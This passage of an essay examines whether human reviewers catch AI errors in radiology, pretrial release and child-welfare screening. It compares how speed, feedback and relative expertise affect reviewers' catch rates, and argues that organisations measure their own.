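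Accountability is the simplest of these to defend. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and can complain to a professional body if the explanation is poor. Sánchez contrasts this with responsibility for an algorithm, which is spread among developers, hospitals and users. A doctor can be accountable without improving accuracy, but it seems unfair to hold someone accountable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by five radiology societies, warns that tiredness and staff shortages may make automation bias worse, and the reviewer usually controls neither.

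The argument from context is that a doctor may know what a patient wants or how they live, while the AI has only a scan. Sánchez lists this among the claims that nobody has tested by direct comparison. The argument is plausible for treatment decisions but less so for reading a mammogram, because the radiologist may never meet the woman.

Review could also let people stop a failing system. This is the most important of the three for safety, but it is hard for a person who reviews one case at a time. Suppose a software update doubles the AI's error rate from 1% to 2%. A radiologist who reads 50 cases a day and catches 80% of the errors would go from noticing two a week to four, a change that is easy to miss without keeping a tally. Sánchez notes that hospital staff did not detect the poor performance of the Epic sepsis model in routine use. Stopping a failing system therefore depends on someone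 counting errors across many reviewers and having the authority to turn the system off.

Green's critics are right that a reviewer who catches few of an AI's errors can still be useful. But a hospital that keeps a reviewer for accountability or context shouldn't also count that reviewer as protection against the AI's errors unless it has measured how many of them the reviewer catches.

### Human review outside medicine

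Two studies have tested reviewers of algorithms in American public services, using real decisions.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average across all the judges would have hidden this difference, just as the average effect of AI in Agarwal's experiment hid large differences between radiologists.

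Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found more encouraging results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They studied workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. These errors occurred in practice, whereas in most medical experiments the researchers plant them. But they came from faulty inputs, and workers with access to the family's records may find such errors easier to notice than a flaw in the model's reasoning.

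So reviewers outside medicine also range from harmful to useful, and three differences affect how far the medical figures apply to them.

The first is speed. A radiologist can normally finish reading a scan before anyone acts on it. Someone supervising an AI agent that sends messages or changes files may see an error only after it has taken effect. A reviewer who has only seconds for each decision may also catch a smaller share of errors than a radiologist does. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimates more weight under a ten-second limit.

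Reviewers also differ in the feedback they get. A programmer who reviews AI-written code can run it and may discover a fault within minutes, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn that a woman had cancer, or never find out. Judges see whether the people they release commit crimes, but not whether the people they detain would have. Better feedback should help reviewers learn which of the AI's outputs to reject, although it won't help with faults that the tests don't cover.

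The third difference is how the reviewer's expertise compares with the AI's. In AI-STREAM, breast specialists improved on the AI, but general radiologists with the same software did not. The programmers who did better with an AI agent were working with a very weak one, so their success is poor evidence of how well people can review a stronger system. As AI improves at a task, more of its reviewers will, like the general radiologists, fail to improve on it, and its remaining errors are likely to be harder for them to see.

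A bank, a court or a software company therefore can't assume that its catch rates match those from radiology. It can measure its own with the same method, which requires as many errors for loan applications as for mammograms. A software company may collect those errors in a week if its tests reveal them quickly, while a court may never learn the right answer for half of its cases.
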